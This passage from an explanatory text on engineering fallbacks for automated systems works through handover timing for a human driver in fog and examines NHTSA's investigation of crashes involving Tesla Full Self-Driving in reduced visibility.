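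Gao and colleagues make the same point about other machines. A mobile robot has to stop within the free space ahead of it, allowing for sensing delays, braking distance and path-following errors. An arm has to correct its contact with an object before the force grows too large. They add that rare long delays matter even when the average is short, so the engineer should measure how often a response misses its deadline.

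When the fallback is a person, the delays are longer. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second towards a fog bank. If the system takes one second to recognise the fog and half a second to raise an alert, and the driver needs another two and a half seconds to look up, understand and brake, the car covers 100 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 52 metres. If the driver can see only 100 metres ahead, the handover comes too late to avoid a stationary car in the fog, even with normal reaction times. The system would have to slow the car before or during the handover.

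The fallback also needs information that the original fault hasn't affected. If glare blinds the camera, a second network using the same camera won't help, but a radar or a person with a sun visor might. Finally, engineers have to test the handover in rollouts that start from the states in which the monitor raises alarms, because a fallback that can balance a pole that starts upright may fail at the angles where it actually takes over.

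### A visibility monitor on public roads

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras, with the human driver as its fallback. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when conditions such as glare degrade the cameras' performance. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reports of crashes in poor visibility.

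NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of the agency's investigation in March 2026 and listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some crashes identified through Tesla's responses, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla judged that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

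The investigation then moved to a more detailed stage, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. NHTSA's July letter suggests that the drivers may not have known that FSD's view was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Digital Trends also reports that a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in October 2026, and the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active.

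The nine crashes are good evidence that a monitor can miss the conditions it is meant to detect, but much weaker evidence about why the driving system failed. NHTSA looked for crashes in poor visibility, so these nine can't be used to estimate how much riskier those conditions are. The count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

NHTSA's findings do not describe how Tesla trained FSD or how much glare, fog and dust its training data contained. The failures could be explained by too few examples of these conditions, or by camera images that no longer contained the vehicle ahead, in which case more examples from the same camera would not have helped. A badly chosen alert threshold or an inattentive driver could also have turned a recoverable situation into a crash. The agency has asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document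 titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

Telling these explanations apart would require the camera images from each crash, the monitor's scores in the seconds before it, and a count of similar situations in the training data. Measuring the added risk would require crash rates per mile in poor visibility and in clear conditions, with FSD on and off. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not broken down by visibility.
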